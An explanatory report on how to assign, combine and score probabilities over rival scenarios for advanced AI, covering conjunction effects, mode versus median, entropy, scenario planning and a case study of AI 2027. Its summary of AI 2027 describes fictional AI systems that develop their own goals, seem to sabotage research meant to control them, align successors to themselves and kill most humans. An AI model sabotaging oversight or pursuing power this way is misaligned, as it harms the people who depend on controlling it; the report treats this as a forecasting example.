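# Assigning, combining and scoring probabilities across rival scenarios for advanced AI

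## What a probability distribution over AI scenarios is

A probability distribution over AI scenarios is a list of ways in which artificial intelligence could develop, with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. Governments, research institutes and private forecasters publish many conflicting scenarios, which range from progress halting near today's level to machines outperforming people at nearly everything within a few years. Nobody knows in advance which will prove right. Expressing this uncertainty as a distribution makes it precise enough for other people to dispute and, once the forecast date has passed, to check.

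*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event, and lists weather, flood risk, finance and epidemics among the fields that routinely issue such forecasts. Forecasting is easier for a weather service because its outcomes are already defined (rain or no rain) and it learns the result the next day. With AI, somebody first has to decide what the possible outcomes are.

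### Scenarios and scenario sets

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go. It can be as short as "AI progress slows down before 2030" or as long as a book. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures" and presents five. In Slow Burn, at one end of the range, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In Take-Off, at the other end, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks.

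A scenario set is a list of scenarios meant to be mutually exclusive, so that no two can both come true, and jointly exhaustive, so that one of them must. The probabilities have to sum to 100% only if both conditions hold. The five British scenarios do not meet these conditions and are not intended to. According to the British report, the real future will include elements of each scenario and could pass from one into another. Dividing 100% among the five would therefore make no sense, because a single future could belong to two of them.

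The five scenarios also don't cover everything. When the office built its original set in 2023, it started with five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. The team discarded the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Anyone assigning probabilities to those five would need a residual category, a "none of these" entry that covers every future they leave out, including the other eight and any that nobody had thought of. The forecasting platform Metaculus has an equivalent for questions about numbers and dates. When a question's range is open-ended, forecasters can place probability beyond its edge.

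Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) come closer to a scenario set in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. Their four classes (progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates) are ranges on one scale, the pace of AI progress, so they overlap much less. But Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities either, because they consider the uncertainty too great. The British office treats likelihoods as outside its scope.

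### A story, a yes-or-no forecast and a distribution

People often confuse these with one another. A narrative is a single scenario told at length, which lets readers think through how one development would lead to the next. One example is AI 2027, a dated account of a very rapid AI takeoff. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and the chance of being right. A narrative does not assign a probability to its scenario, and its authors can publish it without thinking it probable.

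A forecast of one event is a single probability attached to a yes-or-no question. The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* asked how likely it was that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025. The median answer was 60%, and OpenAI did raise it. Such a forecast is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish among the outcomes in which the event doesn't happen. If someone gives explosive AI progress a 10% chance, the remaining 90% covers both a complete standstill and progress somewhat faster than today's, and a government would prepare for those in very different ways.

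If a forecaster gives one AI scenario a 10% probability, the other scenarios share the remaining 90%, and a probability distribution specifies how much of that 90% each one gets. On Metaculus, forecasters enter one probability for a yes-or-no question. For a question with several options, they enter a probability for each, and these must sum to 100%.

### Two forecasters and five scenarios

From here on, this report uses an example with invented forecasters and figures. The forecasters, A and B, divide the possible pace of AI progress from now to a fixed date into five scenarios.

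| Scenario | Pace of progress up to the fixed date | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | little or no gain on today's systems | 10% | 2% |
| Slow | well below the recent pace | 20% | 8% |
| Steady | about the recent pace | 35% | 70% |
| Fast | clearly above the recent pace | 25% | 15% |
| Explosive | many times the recent pace | 10% | 5% |

The five scenarios are adjacent bands on one scale, so every possible pace falls into one of them and the set needs no residual category. A and B both think "steady" is the most likely outcome, but A thinks there is a 65% chance that something else will happen, while B puts that chance at 30%.

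Making and using a table like this one involves four operations. Someone divides the future into the five bands, and could choose different boundaries. Someone elicits the percentages by getting each forecaster to turn a vague expectation into numbers. A reader who wants one distribution instead of two pools A's answers with B's. When the date comes, someone scores both forecasters against what happened.

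### What the percentages mean

The probabilities in the table are degrees of confidence, so A's 10% for explosive progress is how confident A is that it will happen. It cannot be a frequency, because history will run only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists an agent's degree of confidence as one of three main concepts of probability, alongside the support that evidence gives a claim and physical tendencies, such as that of a radium atom to decay. Because each person has their own degree of confidence, A and B can differ without either having made an arithmetic error.

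The probabilities must still follow the standard axioms. No probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Since A gives 25% to fast and 10% to explosive, A must give 35% to "faster than steady", and 40% would be a contradiction. The axioms don't determine which probabilities A should start with, since B's very different column also satisfies them.

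Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. To find it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of the thing supposed:

P(X given Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y), provided P(Y) is above zero.

Given that progress is faster than steady, A's probability that it is explosive is 10/35, or about 29%, and B's is 5/20, or 25%. These are close, so A's overall probability of explosive progress is double B's mainly because A considers faster-than-steady progress more likely.

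The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid), then forecast economic growth and employment under each. This let the researchers separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) similarly estimated the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, and the year in which they will agree if they do.

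### Mode and median

The modal scenario is the most probable one in its set, though its probability may be well under 50%, as A's is. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, so it exists only for a quantity with an order, such as a year, and not for a set of unrelated scenarios.

The mode and median of a distribution over arrival dates can be years apart. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, gives for the year in which an AI system will first be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028 (the mode), but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then, because much of the probability extends into later decades. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some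 point after 2050.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 story, complains that several newspapers compared its old modal year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo had changed his mind somewhat, moving his median from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. But measuring from 2027, the old mode, made the change look larger than it was.

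### Resolution and calibration

Resolution is deciding which outcome occurred, under rules fixed in advance. Metaculus compares those rules to a legal contract, since two forecasters who read a question differently are forecasting different things. A and B's table cannot yet be resolved this way, because "about the recent pace" needs a named measure of progress, a published source for it and exact boundaries between the bands. Without these, each forecaster could claim afterwards to have been right.

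Even a carefully worded question can turn out to be unanswerable. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, meaning its models' ability to change people's minds. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and the question ended without an answer. Metaculus labels such questions Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened and Annulled when events overturn an assumption behind the question, and it scores neither kind.

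Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty separate AI events, such as the release of a certain model by a certain month or a certain score on a test, about ten of them will happen. If twenty-five happen, this forecaster's "20%" has meant something closer to 50%. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. Calibration is therefore a property of a long record, and A and B, who have each given one distribution for one date, have no such record. The field lacks one too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

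### Why anyone wants the numbers

Planning is the most practical reason to use a full distribution. Suppose a ministry can spend £7 million now on preparations that would save it £100 million if progress turns out explosive, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of explosive progress is 10%, as A thinks, the preparations save £10 million on average and are worth buying, but at B's 5% they save only £5 million and are not. A ministry that asked only for the most likely scenario would get the answer "steady" from both and could not tell the two cases apart. Ord makes a similar point with Kokotajlo's distribution, which he divides by American presidential term into 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would be unready in almost two cases out of three.

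Sarma and colleagues warn that a bare percentage is often of little use to a decision-maker, who needs to know whether a given action would change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the path of AI would differ under a particular investment or policy. This is sound advice, but a conditional probability doesn't always measure a policy's effect. Suppose A thinks that Congress would pass a law licensing the largest AI projects with probability 5% in a stall, 10% if progress is slow, 20% if steady, 40% if fast and 60% if explosive. Weighting each figure by A's probability for the scenario gives 0.5 + 2 + 7 + 10 + 6, or 25.5%, for the law overall. Given that the law passes, A's probability of explosive progress is 6/25.5, about 24%, up from 10%. The probability rises because alarm at very fast progress makes the law more likely, so the law's passage is evidence of such progress.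 A planner would be wrong to read the increase as an effect of licensing.

Numerical probabilities also make it easier to compare experts' views. Ord suspects that much of the argument over when transformative AI will arrive comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. One person says the world could change within a few years, while another says that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true of Ord's distribution, whose median is 2038, so percentages are needed to tell whether the two people disagree. Wording can also hide disagreement, as when A and B both call steady the most likely scenario but their probabilities differ greatly.

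Probabilities also let us judge forecasts against what happens. No outcome would prove wrong a forecaster who has only ever said that explosive progress "could well happen", but the probabilities in the table can be compared with the result. If progress is steady, B deserves more credit than A for having given that outcome twice the probability. If progress stalls, A has a five-to-one advantage, having given that outcome 10% when B gave it 2%.

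## Why the most likely detailed scenario is still improbable

Forecaster A considers steady progress the most likely of the five scenarios but gives it only a 35% probability, even though its description is four words long. Published AI scenarios can run to dozens of pages and specify months, companies, laws and the goals of particular AI systems. Every detail has to be right for such a scenario to come true, so its probability is far below 35%, even if the author chose the most likely event at each step.

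### Each detail lowers the probability

A story is a conjunction, a claim that several things all happen. By the conjunction rule, it can't be more probable than any one of its parts, because every future in which X and Y both happen is also a future in which X happens. A, for instance, gives explosive progress a 10% probability and the licensing law a 60% probability if progress is explosive, so the two together have a probability of 6%.

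For a longer story, multiply the probability of each step given all the steps before it:

P(S1 and S2 and … and S10) = P(S1) × P(S2 given S1) × … × P(S10 given S1 to S9).

If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 10.7%. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. An author who is 80% sure of each step will feel confident throughout, but the scenario has almost a 90% chance of going wrong somewhere. At 95% per step, the chance that every step happens is 60% for ten steps and 8% for fifty.

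If each of the ten steps can go only two ways, there are 1,024 possible paths. The author's story is the most probable, at 10.7%, but it will probably not happen. Each rival story is even less likely. For example, one that differs only at the fourth step has a probability of 2.7%.

### Why detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known experiment described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When participants ranked statements about her by probability, about 85% put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky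 and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits their picture of Linda and report the fit as a probability. The feminist detail improves the fit, even though fewer women match the longer description.

Critics have replied that some participants probably read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their ranking was not an error. That objection doesn't apply to another experiment in the same paper, which used professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though no forecaster saw both versions and so nobody could read one as excluding the other. The invasion gave forecasters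 a reason for the break in relations, while the first group had to think of reasons themselves. The fallacy became much less common when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description.

Stories about AI have the same structure as the Polish question. "Congress halts the training of the largest models in 2028" sounds less plausible than "An AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid, and Congress responds by halting the training of the largest models in 2028." But the first statement must be at least as probable, because it covers the power-grid scenario and every other way Congress could halt that training in 2028.

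### A chain of likely steps

Choosing the most likely next step each time doesn't always produce the most likely path. Suppose regulators either leave a company's next model alone (55%) or investigate it (45%). If they investigate, there is a 90% chance that the company delays the release. If they leave it alone, the release could be on schedule (40%), delayed (30%) or early (30%). An author who takes the most likely option at each step writes that regulators do nothing and the model arrives on schedule, which has a probability of 55% × 40%, or 22%. But the most likely path is investigation followed by delay, at 40.5%, and the most likely ending is delay, at 57% across both routes.

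Even the most probable path can look unlike anything that ever happens. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels in which each pixel, independently, has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The single most likely image is entirely black. It is about 10^85 times as probable as any particular image with 5,100 black pixels and 4,900 white ones. But its probability is only about one in 10^2924, so nobody generating such images would ever see it. Mixed images are so numerous that together they have practically all the probability. About 95% of generated images have between 5,000 and 5,200 black pixels. An image generated at random, which would look like grey speckle, is therefore a better example of what these images look like than the most probable one.

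Eli Lifland, the AI 2027 co-author, described this problem on the podcast AXRP in August 2026. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a scenario that follows the most likely development each month will never include it. But over five years, the chance that it never happens is 0.97 to the 60th power, or 16%, and on average it happens 1.8 times. With five independent kinds of drastic event at 3% each, any given month has an 86% chance of passing without one, so the scenario still includes none, but the probability of five years without any is about 0.01%.

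Forecasters can avoid this problem by deciding which features of the future matter, such as the number of major surprises by 2030 or the year a capability arrives, and looking at the distribution of each. In the ten-step story, the most likely path has no departures from the plan, but the most likely number of departures is two, with a probability of 30%.

### Stages that can overrun

A version of this problem also affects forecast dates, and it biases them in a known direction. Forecasters often divide progress toward very capable AI into stages. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, starts with a superhuman coder, which can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, and then more capable systems.

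Suppose there are three independent stages, and the length of each follows a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Let each have a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 1. About two times in three, such a stage takes between 0.37 and 2.7 years. The distribution has a long tail on the right, because a stage can overrun by many years but can't take less than no time. Its peak, or mode, lies well to the left of its median:

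mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 1 year × e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 years.

A scenario that gives each of the three stages its most likely length, 0.37 years, lasts about 1.1 years in total. The median total is near 4 years, and the chance of finishing within 1.1 years is only about 2%. Even the most likely total is longer, at between two and three years. Adding the three stages' medians gives 3 years, which is still below the median total because a stage can overrun by more time than it could save by finishing early.

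The same result is familiar from planning building projects stage by stage, but it depends on the durations being skewed. If the stages could run short by as much as they could run long, modes, medians and averages would coincide and the sum would be about right. The result also depends on the stages being independent, which AI stages may not be, since one breakthrough could shorten all three.

### The most likely scenario depends on the list

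A's modal scenario is steady progress at 35%. Suppose someone splits that band down the middle into "slightly below the recent pace" and "slightly above it", and A gives each half 17.5%. The modal scenario is now fast progress, at 25%, although A has not changed their mind about anything. B's 70% survives the same split, because each half keeps 35%. Only a big lead protects a modal scenario from a change of boundaries. (People also shift their probabilities in response to how a list is divided, which is a separate, psychological effect.)

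Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of expert-level AI has the same feature. Its most likely year falls in the current presidential term, but when Ord groups the years by term, the next term is the most likely. Grouping the years doesn't change the median, which depends on their order.

When the possible outcomes have no natural order, a forecaster can't choose the median. Lifland's example is the goal that an advanced AI would end up with. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors had to name one, and they chose goals that help with almost any purpose, such as gaining resources, which their fictional AI comes to want for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that outcome "maybe 10% or 20%", and thinks any specific goal would be unlikely. The most likely outcome can also depend on how the possibilities are grouped. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 30% to an AI that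 wants what its makers intended and 10% to each of seven specific unintended goals. The intended goal is the most likely of the eight, but an unintended goal of some kind is more likely still, at 70%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first chose the answers they thought most likely to broad questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned at all, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend, and then filled in the specifics. That order is sensible, but it means that which scenario counts as "the most likely" depends on the order of the questions.

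### Entropy and the effective number of scenarios

The probability of the modal scenario doesn't show how the rest is spread. Entropy does. For probabilities p1, p2 and so on, it is

H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when one scenario has 100%, and it is largest when all scenarios are equally probable. Raising e to the power H turns it into an effective number of scenarios: the number of equally likely scenarios that would leave a forecaster just as uncertain. For A, the five terms are 0.230, 0.322, 0.367, 0.347 and 0.230, which add to 1.496, and e^1.496 is about 4.5. A is almost as uncertain as someone who gives each of the five scenarios 20%. B's entropy is 0.964, for an effective number of 2.6.

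The same calculation explains why detailed stories are so improbable. Each step in the ten-step story has an effective number of only 1.65, but these numbers multiply, so the whole story is as uncertain as a choice among about 149 equally likely stories. For the black-and-white image, the effective number is about 2^9997, so a typical image has a probability of roughly 1 in 2^9997.

Entropy has two weaknesses as a summary. It rises when someone divides the categories more finely. Splitting A's steady band in half, for example, would raise A's effective number from 4.5 to 5.7, so comparisons make sense only between people who use the same list. It also doesn't depend on which scenario has which probability. A forecaster who gave explosive progress 35% and steady progress 10%, and otherwise agreed with A, would have the same entropy as A but would recommend very different preparations.

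### The case of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed scenario for advanced AI. It begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. During 2026, coding systems at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating coding, and China steals the leading model. Within about a year of automated coding, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. By then OpenBrain's systems have developed their own goals and seem to be sabotaging research meant to keep them under control. An employee quits and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government figures votes on whether to slow down.

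The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the AI systems shape their successors to share their goals, and the economy fills with robots in 2028. The American and Chinese systems strike a deal that looks like peace but serves the systems themselves, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and gets systems that want what people want, although it never has time to be sure of this. AI 2027 rates the race ending as more likely. It includes the more hopeful slowdown ending to work out what success would involve and also, Lifland says, because a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was.

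The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one in which its authors thought expert-level AI was most likely to arrive. Their median estimates were later, according to a record the AI Futures Project keeps for the two authors with the longest history of forecasts.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, at the start of the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
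| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

2027 was the lead author's median when the writing began, but by publication it was earlier than either median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it engaging, explained that the scenario kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it "would be annoying". He suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that roughly four in five futures would be slower. Lifland similarly said that moving the events by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that they did not know when such AI would arrive.

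In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute written soon after the scenario was published, Max Harms distinguishes a modal narrative, which he thinks ends in human loss of control in late 2027, from a median narrative, which would reach that point around 2030 or 2031. He calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" because it has no wars, CEO scandals or sudden tariffs. Adding such events would make it more realistic overall, but its specific details would become less likely. He also expects most surprises to cause delay, since a breakthrough can save only so much time while a war could delay progress by a decade. This is the same argument as the one from skewed stages. Harms calls the modal narrative more likely than any other particular story, but nobody has calculated that, and choosing the most plausible next step each time does not guarantee it.

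Lifland largely accepts the point that the scenario is too smooth. He told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to avoid a story with too few dramatic events, but probably should have gone further. They held back partly because any specific wild event would have been very unlikely, and critics would have focused on it.

The median forecasts have since shifted in response to events, moving later through 2025 and then starting to move earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

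The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Their main reason for the change was a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance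 of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. A scenario built from the most likely outcome for each month leaves out rare surprises like this one. This surprise shortened the timeline, contrary to what Harms would lead one to expect.

Others draw weaker conclusions from the same METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not bear on whether an AI that excels at research will quickly match experts in every other field, where data may be hard to collect. By the conjunction rule, the probability of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 is the probability of a superhuman AI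 researcher by then, times the probability that, given such a researcher, AI also matches experts in every other field by then. METR's report is strong evidence about the first factor but weak evidence about the second.

The arrival of advanced AI in 2027 is only one element of the *AI 2027* scenario. If that date has a probability of 50%, the middle of the 35–65% range, and Lifland's 10–20% for the AI's goals holds whenever the AI arrives, the probability of both is 5–10%, before counting the theft, the leaked memo or the committee's vote.

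### What an improbable story can still do

Low probability alone is a weak objection to a story. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked to Lifland that however the world turns out, it will contain many unlikely specifics. An accurate history of the next five years would look less probable than AI 2027 if anyone could read it today. The relevant test is whether a story resembles the futures that hold most of the probability, as a random speckled image resembles other speckled images and a black image does not.

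On broad questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and whether governments become involved, *AI 2027* follows what its authors thought most likely. But its pace was at the fast end of what they believed at publication, and it contains fewer surprises than they expected. In his launch post, Kokotajlo wrote that they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. However, the scenario's introduction gives predictive accuracy as the goal, so they can't excuse every wrong prediction by calling the story an illustration.

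Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, partly supports the defence. Published in August 2021, it described the coming years one by one. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting models that reason in written steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million, all before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten adds some misses: the export controls came in 2022 rather than 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and an expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The story was false as a single conjunction but very informative as a set of separate claims. However, its author and his collaborators picked these examples, and nobody has a comparable tally for all the detailed AI stories from 2021 that people have since forgotten.

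A detailed story can be useful even if it doesn't come true. The authors tried for some time to write a slowdown ending that would still turn out well if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it believable. That finding about how little time a fast race leaves for making AI safe would hold even if the race began in 2032. A ministry could also use the story to work out what it would do if a leading model were stolen, without believing that the theft will happen in 2027.

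Lifland says that a scenario feels more pressing and real to readers than an abstract argument does, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that this feeling will lead readers to overestimate the scenario's probability. Publishing the medians prominently from the start would have helped, as would a story set later. AI 2027's two endings diverge in late 2027, after the same theft and the same leap in capability, so the hopeful ending broadens the range of outcomes but not the range of dates. At publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland each put more than half of their probability on expert-level AI arriving after the endings diverge.

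## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities at all

A scenario can be useful without a probability. For example, a ministry can rehearse its response to the theft of an AI model without estimating how likely the theft is. Scenario planners think all scenarios should be used this way. They write several plausible futures and test a plan against each, without saying which is most likely. Forecasters reply that nobody can choose between plans without some view of the odds, and that it is better to state that view than to leave it implicit. The British government, the OECD and several research groups have followed the planners and left probabilities out of their AI scenarios.

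### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario planning grew out of nuclear strategy. After the Second World War the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the US Air Force, tried to calculate how to fight a nuclear war. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recounts that RAND's first attempt produced a plan to swamp Soviet air defences with ageing turboprop bombers, which would carry no bombs because the United States had too little fissile material to arm them. Nobody had any experience of nuclear war from which to estimate the odds, so Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, proposed inventing experience in the form of imaginary case histories.

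The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. According to the Harvard Business Review (2013), Ted Newland and a colleague sent Shell's senior executives their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971. Pierre Wack joined them to win the executives' attention, which he did by telling plausible stories about how the world around Shell might change. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that the company didn't simply hire better forecasters because forecasts do reasonably well until the world changes in a major way, which is when their errors are most expensive.

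Scenario planners argue that nobody can calculate the odds of rare, large changes, because such changes have no track record. A company can still ask whether its refineries would survive a tripling of the oil price, and for that it only needs a scenario plausible enough for managers to take seriously. Planners also argue that probabilities do harm. They look more exact than the guesses behind them, and once one scenario has 40% and the others less, managers plan for that one and stop reading the rest. This brings back the single forecast that the scenarios were supposed to replace.

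The planners have some good evidence from energy forecasting. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, the engineer Granger Morgan compares old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the outcome, and the forecasts did badly. In 1974 a Ford Foundation project published three scenarios for 2000: about 187 quadrillion British thermal units if past growth continued, 124 with better efficiency, and 100 if the country chose to stop growing its energy use. Actual use was about 99. Few analysts in 1974 would have given the zero-growth scenario much weight, and its policies were never adopted, but a company that had tested its plans against all three would have been prepared for energy use that low.

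### What forecasters say in reply

People who use scenarios assign probabilities anyway, but implicitly. Before the 1973 oil shock, Wack told managers that some of his scenarios, in which the industry carried on much as before, would need three miracles at once: in oil discovery, in the willingness of producing countries to pump whatever consumers wanted, and in the absence of wars and accidents. He was applying the conjunction rule without numbers. A former Shell chief economist recalls in *Scenarios over 50 years* (2022) that colleagues on the scenario team thought oil exporters would probably struggle to recycle their surplus revenue. The exporters did not struggle, but because the team put no number on its view, it is hard to say now how wrong it was.

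Many people who build quantitative scenarios prefer an even number of them, because they have long suspected that readers given three tend to pick the middle one and treat it as the forecast.

Forecasters also argue that a plan which does well in four scenarios out of five can't be judged without probabilities. The ministry deciding whether to spend £7 million on preparations that might save £100 million does better not to spend in every scenario except explosive progress, yet at forecaster A's probabilities it should spend. Some decision rules do without probabilities, such as minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Preparing needlessly wastes £7 million and failing to prepare could forgo a net £93 million, so the rule favours preparing. But it would favour preparing even if the chance of explosive progress were one in a million, when the expected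 saving would be far less than £7 million.

A handful of vivid scenarios can also narrow people's sense of what might happen, the opposite of what planners intend. A reader who has absorbed three long, detailed stories finds it harder to imagine a fourth route to the same result. Tetlock's own experiments, in which imagining scenarios inflated the probabilities people gave, point the same way. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that adding probabilities would help, because someone influenced by a vivid story will give it too high a probability. The remedy is to include a residual category and search deliberately for other routes, as well as assigning probabilities.

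Researchers can test whether numerical probabilities give false precision. In *Value of Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarser categories that phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely" express. Accuracy fell consistently, so the finer distinctions had contained information. However, those questions resolved fairly soon. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from guessers three to five years out, and most AI scenarios run at least that far. The planners' doubts about precision are therefore still reasonable for a claim about 2035.

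Some of the disagreement also comes from confusing a single story with a category of outcomes. Morgan points out that probabilities attach to regions of possible futures, not to single paths through them. A planner is therefore right that a probability for *AI 2027* as written would be useless, because it describes one path. But "expert-level AI by the end of 2027" covers a great many paths, so a probability for it is meaningful.

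### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have also argued about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions to 2100. The team used six computer models and many assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, and argued that nobody could say how likely any of the scenarios was. The IPCC then estimated that the scenarios would lead to 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100.

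The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that a response to global warming has to begin with how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarized his side's argument that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will invent their own, without the techniques that keep known biases in check. For example, someone who sees only a range of 1.4 to 5.8°C, and treats every value in it as equally likely, will put the chance of more than 4.9°C at 0.9/4.4, or about 20%. Climate researchers who analysed the uncertainties in 2001 put 90% of the probability between 1.7 and 4.9°C, which leaves about 5% above 4.9°C. A city planning its sea defences might act on a 20% chance and ignore a 5% one.

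Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, answered that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated experiments and observed frequencies, and that neither is available for the future of a society. This reply is weak as it stands because it rules out only frequencies, and the probabilities in dispute are degrees of confidence.

Nakicenovic made a better case three years later, with Lempert and other colleagues, in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. They argue that a consensus distribution is dangerous in that situation because it may describe the world badly and lead people to concentrate resources in the wrong place, and because politicians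 will believe whichever experts' numbers suit the policies they already prefer.

One proposal is to reverse the usual order of work. Analysts start with the available policies and run each through a very large number of simulated futures, rather than first agreeing on probabilities and then choosing the best policy. They look for a policy that does acceptably in most of the futures, then study the ones in which it fails and search for cheap ways to hedge. They use only a few probabilities, and only at the end. One climate study produced a chart showing how likely severe damage and high climate variability would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. A politician can then judge whether those conditions are that likely, which is much easier than naming an exact probability.

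Lempert and colleagues consider their method more subjective in many respects, since analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies to test. They also accept that the traditional order works better where the science sets clear limits to the problem or where there is little scope for hedging against several dangers at once. So the planners' most careful defence is a claim about when to use probabilities and how many to use, not a case for doing without them.

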